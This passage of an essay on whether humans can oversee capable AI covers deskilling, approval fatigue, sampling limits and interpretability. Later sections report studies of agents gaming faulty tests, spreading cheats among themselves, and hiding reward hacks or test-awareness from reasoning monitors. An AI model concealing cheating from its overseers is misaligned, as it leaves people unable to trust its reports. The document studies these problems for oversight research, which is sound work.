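In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation can leave people less able to take over from it. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch for faults and step in when the automatic system fails. Mackworth had found that people cannot watch well for more than about half an hour. Stepping in requires skills that fade without use. It also requires knowing what the system is currently doing, and an operator who has not been controlling it needs time to work that out. The operator also tends to take over when something unusual has happened, and so needs more skill than normal.

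Bainbridge also argued that if a computer is given a job because it can weigh more factors and decide faster than a person, no person can check each of its decisions as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

She also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack this experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training.

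Her paper was an argument based on earlier research, mostly about industrial plants and aircraft. It makes the testable prediction that people who work with a capable machine should become worse at doing the same task without it.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The best-known test of this prediction comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors, the share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of six points with a margin of error from 1.6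 to 10.5 points.

The researchers told The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, that every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, called the result the first real-world evidence that might indicate skill loss from AI in diagnostic colonoscopy. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might explain the result. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the mix of patients, the season or an existing trend could have contributed.

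A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Group | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
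|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7 doctors) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6 doctors) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. Their trial also has weaknesses that could hide a loss. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and doctors who are still learning should improve over two years anyway. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about five points, almost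 as large as the fall in the Polish study.

By contrast, a third study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reported that doctors who had first trained with AI performed better later, though it evaluated only six doctors. The evidence therefore does not establish that working with AI causes lasting skill loss. Even a temporary drop would matter for oversight, because overseers have to notice the machine's mistakes while they rely on it.

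Colonoscopy also depends on visual skill, whereas a person who oversees a coding agent mostly needs to understand what it has built. The experiment by Balepur and colleagues, in which coding agents lowered people's comprehension of their own programs, is closer to that case. But it measured what people failed to learn about a new program, not whether they lost a skill they already had.

### Approving what an agent asks

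Many AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Users who see these requests all day may stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. In *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 per cent of these requests.

The measured approval rate of 93 per cent does not by itself show inattention, because a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know how many of the approved actions were bad, or how approvals change over a session. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking the time people spend on each review. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same and the work gets no simpler, attention is probably slipping. They acknowledge that this is also workplace surveillance,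 and that employers could use the data to judge staff.

Experienced users often stop approving individual actions. Another Anthropic report, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. They may have replaced a tedious form of oversight with a better one, or they may be stepping in after more has already gone wrong, and the rates fit both explanations.

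Evidence that supervising AI is tiring comes mainly from workers' own reports. In 2026, researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) described a survey of US workers in *Harvard Business Review* and called the exhaustion "AI brain fry". According to a summary by the design agency Big Medium, workers whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported 14 per cent more mental effort, 12 per cent more mental fatigue and 19 per cent more information overload than those whose tools needed little. One engineering manager said the experience was "like I had a dozen browser tabs open in my head". Reported productivity rose as people went from one tool to three, and fell with more than three.

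The BCG researchers also linked this fatigue to more employee errors, but people with harder jobs may both supervise more AI and feel more tired, and a survey cannot easily separate the effect of the job from that of supervising AI. However, burnout, which the researchers distinguished from mental fatigue, was 15 per cent lower among workers who used AI to replace routine tasks. This is consistent with *From Delegation to Action Approval*, in which most developers said that agents reduced their mental effort, even though many found the remaining checks demanding.

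Mitchell and colleagues combine these ideas in the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, people who supervise an agent do less of the underlying work and lose practice. They then pay less attention because they seldom have to step in, and judge the agent's output by shortcuts such as how fluent it sounds. People who start a new kind of work with an agent may never acquire the skill.

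They add that the damage could spread to the AI. Companies train many models on human approval, and a tired person tends to approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim. A model trained on those approvals would learn to produce more output like that, which would make careful review even less likely. An agent that could predict what its overseer won't inspect could also hide its failures there.

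This position paper reports no experiment that tests the whole chain. Short-term loss of attention is well established, although attention recovers with rest. The evidence for loss of skill over months is much weaker, and the Polish doctors were using an aid, not supervising an agent. The feedback loop through training is plausible but has not been tested directly.

### Whether better design would fix it

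One reply is that these problems come from poor design, since oversight doesn't have to be a long series of nearly identical requests. Mitchell and colleagues largely agree. They propose that organisations decide in advance what an agent may do without asking, group related actions for review, and plant known errors to check that reviewers are paying attention. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular work without AI. The evidence for most of these measures comes from tasks much simpler than supervising an agent.

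The research on rarity suggests that fewer requests should help reviewers, because failures would make up a larger share of what they see. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 actions were bad. If software clears nine-tenths of the harmless actions, the reviewer sees only 109 actions, including the 10 bad ones, so failures rise from one in 100 to about one in 11. The reviewer has much less to read and more reason to expect a problem. But this works only if the software clears no bad actions, because the reviewer never sees what it clears.

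Researchers have tested planted failures the most thoroughly. Airport screening software already inserts a false image of a gun or bomb into the scan of a real bag, records whether the screener caught it, and tells them afterwards that it was a test. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tried a similar method with students who searched for letters. In one experiment, detection of real targets rose from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent when the researchers added planted targets, with no significant increase in false alarms.

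The method has a serious limit for oversight. When students searched for both T and O but the researchers planted only one of the letters, detection of the other did not improve. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes and did not make them search more of the display. Planted errors might therefore keep a reviewer alert to deleted files or leaked passwords without helping them notice a kind of failure that nobody thought to plant. Planting errors at the rates used in these experiments would also add a lot of work, since searches with planted targets made up between a sixth and a quarter of the total.

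Other remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues list more failures, including showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Having two people search has had mixed results, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over screening by two people.

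Taylor and colleagues removed the effect of rarity completely by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was present. But this produces a suspect every time, even when nothing is wrong, so an overseer eventually has to decide whether the suspect really is a target. When other researchers added that decision as a second step, the effect returned.

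Better evidence supports breaks, at least against the vigilance decrement. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rests, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced missed signals and slow reactions. Breaks this short take little time, while swapping people every half-hour would require at least two overseers for each post. Drugs and brain stimulation might extend an overseer's attention, but they would not restore skills that had faded from lack of practice.

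Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. The World Economic Forum's opinion piece *The oversight paradox* makes the same case for people who work with AI, and compares them to pilots who must regularly fly without the autopilot. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that a little practice is enough. Its 19 doctors performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after AI was introduced, an average of 34 each, and their detection rate in those procedures fell. If AI caused the fall, occasional unaided work did not prevent it, and an organisation would have to find out how much practice is needed.

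## Whether an overseer must know more as the system does more

Premise 2 is that good oversight needs more information as the system does more. The simplest argument for it is that agents write faster than people read. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 2,250 words a minute. That is more than nine times the average reading speed estimated from 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019).

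Many models write faster than this. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* reports that the flagship model of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, writes 78.1 tokens a second. The team behind vLLM, open-source software for running language models, reported a system that delivered 230 tokens a second to each user, more than four times what most providers reported for the same model. An agent running at that speed would write about 43 times as fast as a person reads.

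So nobody can oversee a busy agent by reading all of its output. But this supports premise 2 only if an overseer has no quicker way to judge the work.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The best-known general argument that a controller must match what it controls comes from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1956 he described control as a game. A disturbance occurs, the controller sees it and picks a response, and the two together determine the outcome. The controller wants the same outcome whatever the disturbance. Ashby's law of requisite variety limits how far it can succeed:

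H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

H is entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Zheng and Meister used to estimate throughput. Suppose a program can fail in eight equally likely ways, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. Its overseer has only two possible responses, which can remove at most 1 bit. At least 2 bits remain, so the program can still end up in at least four different states.

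Suppose the overseer uses one response for four of the faults and the other for the remaining four. The law assumes that different faults under the same response lead to different outcomes, so each group produces four outcomes. At best, both groups produce the same four. The overseer would need eight responses to reach a single outcome every time.

The law also implies that a controller cannot remove uncertainty faster than it can transmit information, because it must register each disturbance and choose a response. If disturbances arrived at 1,000 bits per second, a lone overseer with a throughput of 10 would leave at least 990 bits per second uncontrolled. Ashby applied this limit to politics too, and held that even a dictator has only one person's power to regulate a country.

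Premise 2 does not follow, because one response can often handle many disturbances. A stop button brings a program to the same halted state whichever of the eight faults occurred, and restoring yesterday's backup undoes any of a thousand different bad edits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a reference page by Heylighen and Joslyn, therefore subtracts a further term, K, for "buffering", meaning variety that disappears without a matching response. If each response in the example produced one outcome for every two faults, K would be 1 bit, and the minimum number of outcomes would fall from four to two.

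Many people cite a stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web rejects this version because it leaves out K. Its counterexample is a bacterium that searches for food and avoids poisons with only two actions: moving at random more often, or less often. The bacterium cannot tell most dangers apart, but it usually escapes them all.

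The law also treats every difference in outcome as something to remove, whereas most overseers accept a wide range of outcomes. A coding agent might write a correct function in hundreds of ways, and a reviewer has no reason to insist on one of them.

Even when a system needs many different responses, one person does not have to supply them all. The response term covers the whole controller, which can include a team, automatic tests and fixed rules. Ashby noted that a well-organised team of n people might control perhaps n times as much as one person, and that a controller can build another with greater capacity than its own. For example, an engineer can design a thermostat that responds to each draught in a building. The engineer still needs to know that the thermostat works, just as an overseer who relies on automatic checks needs to know that the checks work.

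Under the law, how much an overseer must know depends on how many distinct things can go wrong, and this may grow more slowly than the work. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices and makes independent mistakes in 1 per cent of them. Specifying which invoices are wrong takes about 81 bits, or about 810 bits for 10,000 invoices, so the information needed grows in proportion to the work. But if every mistake comes from one wrong tax rate, correcting that rate fixes them all, however many invoices there are.

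At 10 bits per second, an overseer would absorb even 81 bits in about eight seconds. Nearly all the effort goes into finding the faulty invoices, so the overseer's workload depends mainly on whether they can find faults without examining every invoice.

### Governing through summaries

An overseer can avoid having to know more by relying on summaries, if the system has the right structure. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex systems in nature and society are mostly "nearly decomposable", meaning that they consist of parts that interact weakly with each other but have strong interactions within them. Each part behaves almost independently over a short period, but over a long period it is affected by totals or averages of what the other parts do. Someone who studies how two nations deal with each other therefore need not follow every citizen.

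Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's behaviour. With ten rooms of 20 cubicles each, an observer needs ten readings instead of 200, and still needs only ten if the rooms are divided into smaller cubicles.

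Structure of this kind can also make faults much easier to find. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who could test only complete combinations would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock were faulty and clicked whenever a dial reached its correct setting, the burglar could solve each dial separately and would need only about 500. Similarly, a developer who can test each part of a program separately only has to add up the checks for each part, rather than deal with combinations of faults that multiply across the whole program.

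In a system with several levels, the information an overseer needs might grow only with the logarithm of the work the system does. A system of a million parts, for example, could be arranged in groups of ten, with ten groups in each larger group, and so on for six levels. To find a faulty part, an overseer would start at the top, read ten summaries at each level, and follow the worst one down, reading 60 in all. If the system were ten times larger, the overseer would read 70.

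Overseeing a system through layers of summaries works only if a fault shows up at every level. If an agent handles 100,000 customer records and wrongly erases one, the daily error rate barely changes. An overseer who relies on summaries can therefore spot drift and widespread failure but is likely to miss a single serious mistake.

The parts also have to be nearly separate. Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are like this, although he thought such systems were common in practice. The economy is a partial exception, because household consumption is strongly linked to most industries. Software has similar exceptions, such as a login system that every other part uses. AI agents may weaken this separation when they change other parts of the code while fixing one problem, as the developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found.

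Simon also warned that complex systems without this structure may largely escape human understanding, because people would have to work out too many interactions between their parts. He left open how much of the world is arranged in levels, and how far people fail to notice the parts that are not.

### Checking a sample

An overseer can also examine some of a system's actions at random. If a share p of the actions are faulty, one random check misses with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one fault with probability q, the overseer needs:

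n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

The formula does not include the total number of actions, so an overseer who wants a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 per cent of actions needs 299 checks whether the system took 100,000 actions or 100 billion. By this standard, the need for information stops growing as the system does more, and premise 2 is false.

Rare faults are much more expensive to find. The table assumes five minutes for each check and a working year of 2,080 hours.

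| Share of actions that are faulty | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 6 working weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1.2 working years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 120 working years |

The formula also assumes that the overseer recognises every fault in the sample. In the baggage-screening experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30 per cent of targets that appeared in 1 per cent of images. An overseer who missed faults at the same rate would need 427 checks instead of 299.

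An overseer who finds one fault knows there is a problem to investigate, but the other faults remain. If 299 random checks find nothing, the overseer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of actions are faulty, but a million actions could still include nearly 10,000 faulty ones.

Whether sampling defeats premise 2 therefore depends on the standard the overseer must meet. A company may accept a fixed rate of spelling mistakes in customer emails, and a fixed number of checks is then enough, however many emails it sends. But it may tolerate no more than one wrongly deleted database a year, however many agents it runs. If the agents then do ten times as much work, the acceptable error rate falls to a tenth, and the overseer needs about ten times as many checks. So sampling works for common faults but not for rare, grave ones, where the need for information still grows in proportion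 to the work, as the argument against human oversight requires.

An overseer who knows where to look can sometimes get round this. Suppose one action in a million wrongly deletes data, but only one in 10,000 deletes anything. Then one deletion in 100 is wrong, and 299 checks are enough if the overseer checks only deletions. Concentrating attention on risky actions, as Foster proposes, can help for this reason.

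If someone can specify the danger exactly, a small trusted mechanism of the kind Foster describes may be able to block it. People then have to verify only that mechanism, not the agent's open-ended behaviour. For example, a payment system might refuse any transfer above £500 to an unfamiliar account. This rule is no harder to verify when the agent makes a million transfers than when it makes ten. A machine-checked proof that a program can never do a certain thing has the same advantage.

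But an agent could still send £499 to the same account a hundred times. Foster notes that an agent's failure may be spread across a series of decisions that each look reasonable. A reviewer who samples single transfers would also miss the problem, and would have to examine whole sequences to find it. Longer sequences take longer to check and can go wrong in many more ways.

### Faults that hide or spread

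The sampling formula assumes that faults, like defective bolts in a crate, do not change when someone inspects them. An AI agent's faults may be harder to recognise because the agent has learned during training to hide them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues on agents that cheated at programming tasks. During training, researchers used a monitor of the agents' written reasoning to penalise cheating. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed their intention.

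Sampling quickly becomes impractical when faults are concealed. If 1 per cent of actions are faulty and a check detects only one fault in 100, the overseer needs about 30,000 checks instead of 299. If checking detects none of the faults, no number of checks is enough.

Faults may also pass from one agent to another. Vaid tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Each agent received a programming task with one test that expected a wrong answer. It was instructed not to cheat on the tests and to report any task it could not complete as specified. An honest agent could either submit correct code that failed the faulty test or report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that passed, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

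In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Cheating by one agent could also spread through a larger group. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Over the experiment, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

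As a fault spreads among agents, it becomes easier to find, but the overseer has less time to find it. When only one of 256 agents is cheating, an overseer has to check 244 of them for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. When 11 per cent are cheating, about 26 checks are enough, and at 30 per cent, nine are enough, but by then the fault has reached dozens of agents. If the overseer takes a week to complete a sample, the estimate may already be out of date.

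Catching a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34 per cent) who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. That rate is hard to interpret alone, because between 6 and 44 per cent of the same model's agents cheated when the record was empty, depending on whether they had read that code passing the tests would be accepted. A more direct comparison added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater. With that line, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

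An overseer of connected agents therefore needs to know whether a piece of work is bad and, if so, which agents have seen it. The shared record strongly links agents that might otherwise work separately, which weakens Simon's argument for relying on summaries. The number of possible links also grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

A fault that spreads may still have a single cause that an overseer can remove. Every cheat in these experiments was a way of passing a faulty test, so correcting the test would have removed the reason to cheat. Vaid recommends labelling code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the label is applied. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82 per cent did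 if the record had already marked it as accepted. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it spreading.

It is uncertain how often this happens in real use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no honest solution could pass. In the large networks, cheating spread on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. Models also differed sharply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues, in a different setting, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did. An overseer should therefore be cautious about assuming that a model that resisted copying in one setting will resist it in another.

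## Whether people can understand systems too large to hold in mind

Sampling and summaries reduce how much an overseer has to look at, but the overseer still has to understand the system well enough to recognise a fault. Modern AI models contain billions of numbers, and a person who can reason with about four chunks of information at a time cannot hold such a system in mind. Whether this prevents effective oversight depends on what the overseer needs the understanding for.

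Understanding can be defined practically by what it lets a person do. Someone who understands a system can predict what it will do in a new case, identify what would have changed its output, and notice when the output is wrong. These abilities don't necessarily require knowing how the system works inside. A driver who can't explain an engine can still predict that the car will stall on a cold morning, learn that a longer warm-up prevents it, and notice when the brakes feel wrong.

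### Stepping through a model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton described a much stricter standard called simulatability. A model meets it if a person can take the input and the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time.

Suppose a model prices flats at £100,000, plus £4,000 for each square metre and £30,000 for each bathroom. A person can work out in under a minute that it would price a flat of 50 square metres with one bathroom at £330,000. They can also see that a second bathroom would add £30,000, and that the model will overprice a flat with a leaking roof, because the formula doesn't include the building's condition. With a model this small, a person who can step through the calculation can do all three.

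A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person who did one per second without sleeping would take about 6,300 years. They would then have the token but probably not know why the model produced it, because a single multiplication means nothing to a human reader.

Lipton pointed out that simple kinds of model also fail this test if they are big enough. A decision tree, for example, is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million endpoints. A person can trace one decision in 20 steps, but cannot keep the whole tree in mind or say in general what it will do.

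Overseers can learn something about a large model without looking inside it. If an AI system refuses a loan, the overseer can resubmit the application with the income raised by £5,000 and see whether the decision changes. But a system with 50 yes-or-no inputs has 1,225 pairs of inputs that could be varied together, and about a million billion possible applications. From experiments like this, the overseer learns about cases close to the ones they tried. An AI agent's input may be an entire program and a week of messages, so one case is seldom close to another.

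### Whether explanations help people catch errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people catch more of a model's mistakes when they can see how it works. In a series of experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model much like the one above. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its predictions. For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

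People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But when the model priced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, they were worse at correcting the mistake than people who could not see the formula. The likely reason is information overload, since studying the formula takes attention away from the flat. In a follow-up, pointing out the odd combination of rooms largely removed the disadvantage.

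The experiment shows that one kind of understanding can improve while another gets worse. The model was about the simplest anyone would use, so the problem was not that the formula was too hard to follow.

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, but these explanations can lead people to rely on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. When the model's answer came with an explanation, people relied on the answer more, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained contradictions.

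In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), people who could question an AI system about its decisions on loan applications understood it better, and trusted it more, than people who saw the same kind of information on a dashboard. Yet both groups accepted too many of its wrong recommendations, and a chat assistant built on a language model made this worse. The researchers suspected an "illusion of explanatory depth", a term the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil introduced in 2002. In Rozenblit and Keil's study, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then lowered their ratings after having to write out how the devices worked. Overseers' own ratings of how well they understand a system are therefore a poor test of their understanding.

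Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people mazes to solve with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations made little difference for easy mazes, which people could check without them. For hard mazes, they reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted, if following the explanation was much easier than solving the maze. This may also be why sources helped in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, since a reader can look up a source but can only judge how convincing an explanation seems.

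Whether people learn from an AI's explanations also depends on how they use them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they hadn't used before, and assigned about half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more careful.

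### Tracing one output through a model

Interpretability researchers try to explain in human terms what happens inside an AI model. In a joint review on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, researchers from several AI organisations compare the task to biology, because a model's mechanisms emerge in training without anyone programming them. Interpretability researchers then have to reduce what they find to something small enough for a person to read.

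In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a language model took to produce one token. A language model's artificial neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so the team first trained a second, more readable model to imitate part of the original. It replaces the neurons with up to 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Only about a hundred features are active at each token.

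The largest replacement model built for a small test model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of a set of moderately difficult prompts. The researchers therefore add a correction for each prompt they study so that the two models' outputs match exactly, but the models may still reach that output in different ways.

The researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the output. One prompt named a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and gave the first letter of its acronym. The model correctly continued with "DAG". The resulting graph showed features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features for their initial letters, which combined to produce the answer. The word "National" appeared to have little influence, but the researchers think it affected which words the model attended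 to, something the method does not explain.

Even for a short prompt, a complete graph can have millions of connections. An algorithm removes the parts that contribute least to the output. This typically cuts the number of features and other points to about a tenth, while the share of the model's behaviour that the graph explains falls by 20 per cent. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of connections remain, too many for a person to take in at once. The researchers follow the main paths in an interactive display and group similar features until the diagram has only a few boxes. To check the result, they change a feature's strength in the original model and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. They generally do, with some exceptions.

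When Anthropic announced the method in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), it said that a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of only tens of words. According to Knowledge Atlas, an online summary of the research, only about a quarter of prompts yield satisfying insight, so the method suits exploration better than bulk analysis. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 in an hour. With one graph for each token and two hours for each graph, a person would need about 173 working years to explain that hour of output.

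No overseer would want to explain every token, but choosing which ones to explain is difficult. An agent's decision to delete a file may develop over thousands of tokens, and each graph covers only one token. A graph also shows only what was active on the prompt it was made from. If a model has learned to behave badly in response to a certain phrase, graphs made from prompts without that phrase may show nothing unusual.

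Some researchers think the original neurons are easier to read than this work assumes. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. In an early image-recognition model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Ordinary design improvements raised that share to 99 to 100 per cent without changing the model's size or training data. If this holds for language models generally, researchers could study a model directly, without building an imitation of it. But the model would still be large. A person who spent one minute on each of five million neurons would need 40 working years, and would still have to learn how the neurons work together.

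### From mechanisms to descriptions

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of AI models. The team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic is starting to base monitors of its deployed models on tools that do this, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

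One reason for the change is that overseers may soon learn less from what a model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the easiest ways to follow their work. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

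*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes one way to turn a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model receives a list of numbers representing the model's state at one moment and writes a description of it. A second copy reconstructs the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstructed numbers as close as possible to the originals, so the description has to carry information about the model's state.

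Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The descriptions are much quicker to use than attribution graphs, because a person can read 100 words in about 25 seconds. But the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being understandable or faithful, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods, such as varying the prompt. Without such checks, an overseer might accept a fluent but wrong description, as people did with the explanations in the user studies.

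### What a readable account can omit

Making a large amount of information readable means leaving most of it out. If a model's state at one moment is a list of 4,000 16-bit numbers, it takes up 64,000 bits. A 100-word description has about 600 characters, or roughly 600 bits at the usual estimate of one bit per character of English. Much of the discarded detail may be irrelevant to an overseer, but whoever or whatever writes the description decides what to keep.

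Pressure to produce a good-looking account can also change what the account contains. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for reward hacks was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. In a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Google reports that words associated with such cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

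If the number of cheats rose in line with the signs of cheating, then for every 100 cheats at the start of training there were 126 at the end, and the number the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. The number it did mention fell from 89 to 80, so an overseer who read only the reasoning, and judged by how often it mentioned cheating, would have thought the model was becoming more honest.

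Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google analysed one small run, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. The direction matches the earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which agents learned to conceal their cheating from a monitor.

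The result also supports part of the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues propose, in which training on people's approval makes a model's output less informative. An automatic penalty created the pressure here, but people might have a similar effect if they reward reports that contain no bad news. Overseers therefore need a way to compare an account of the work with the work itself. Google's researchers noticed the problem because they examined the solutions as well as the reasoning.

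### Minimum understanding or tested reliability

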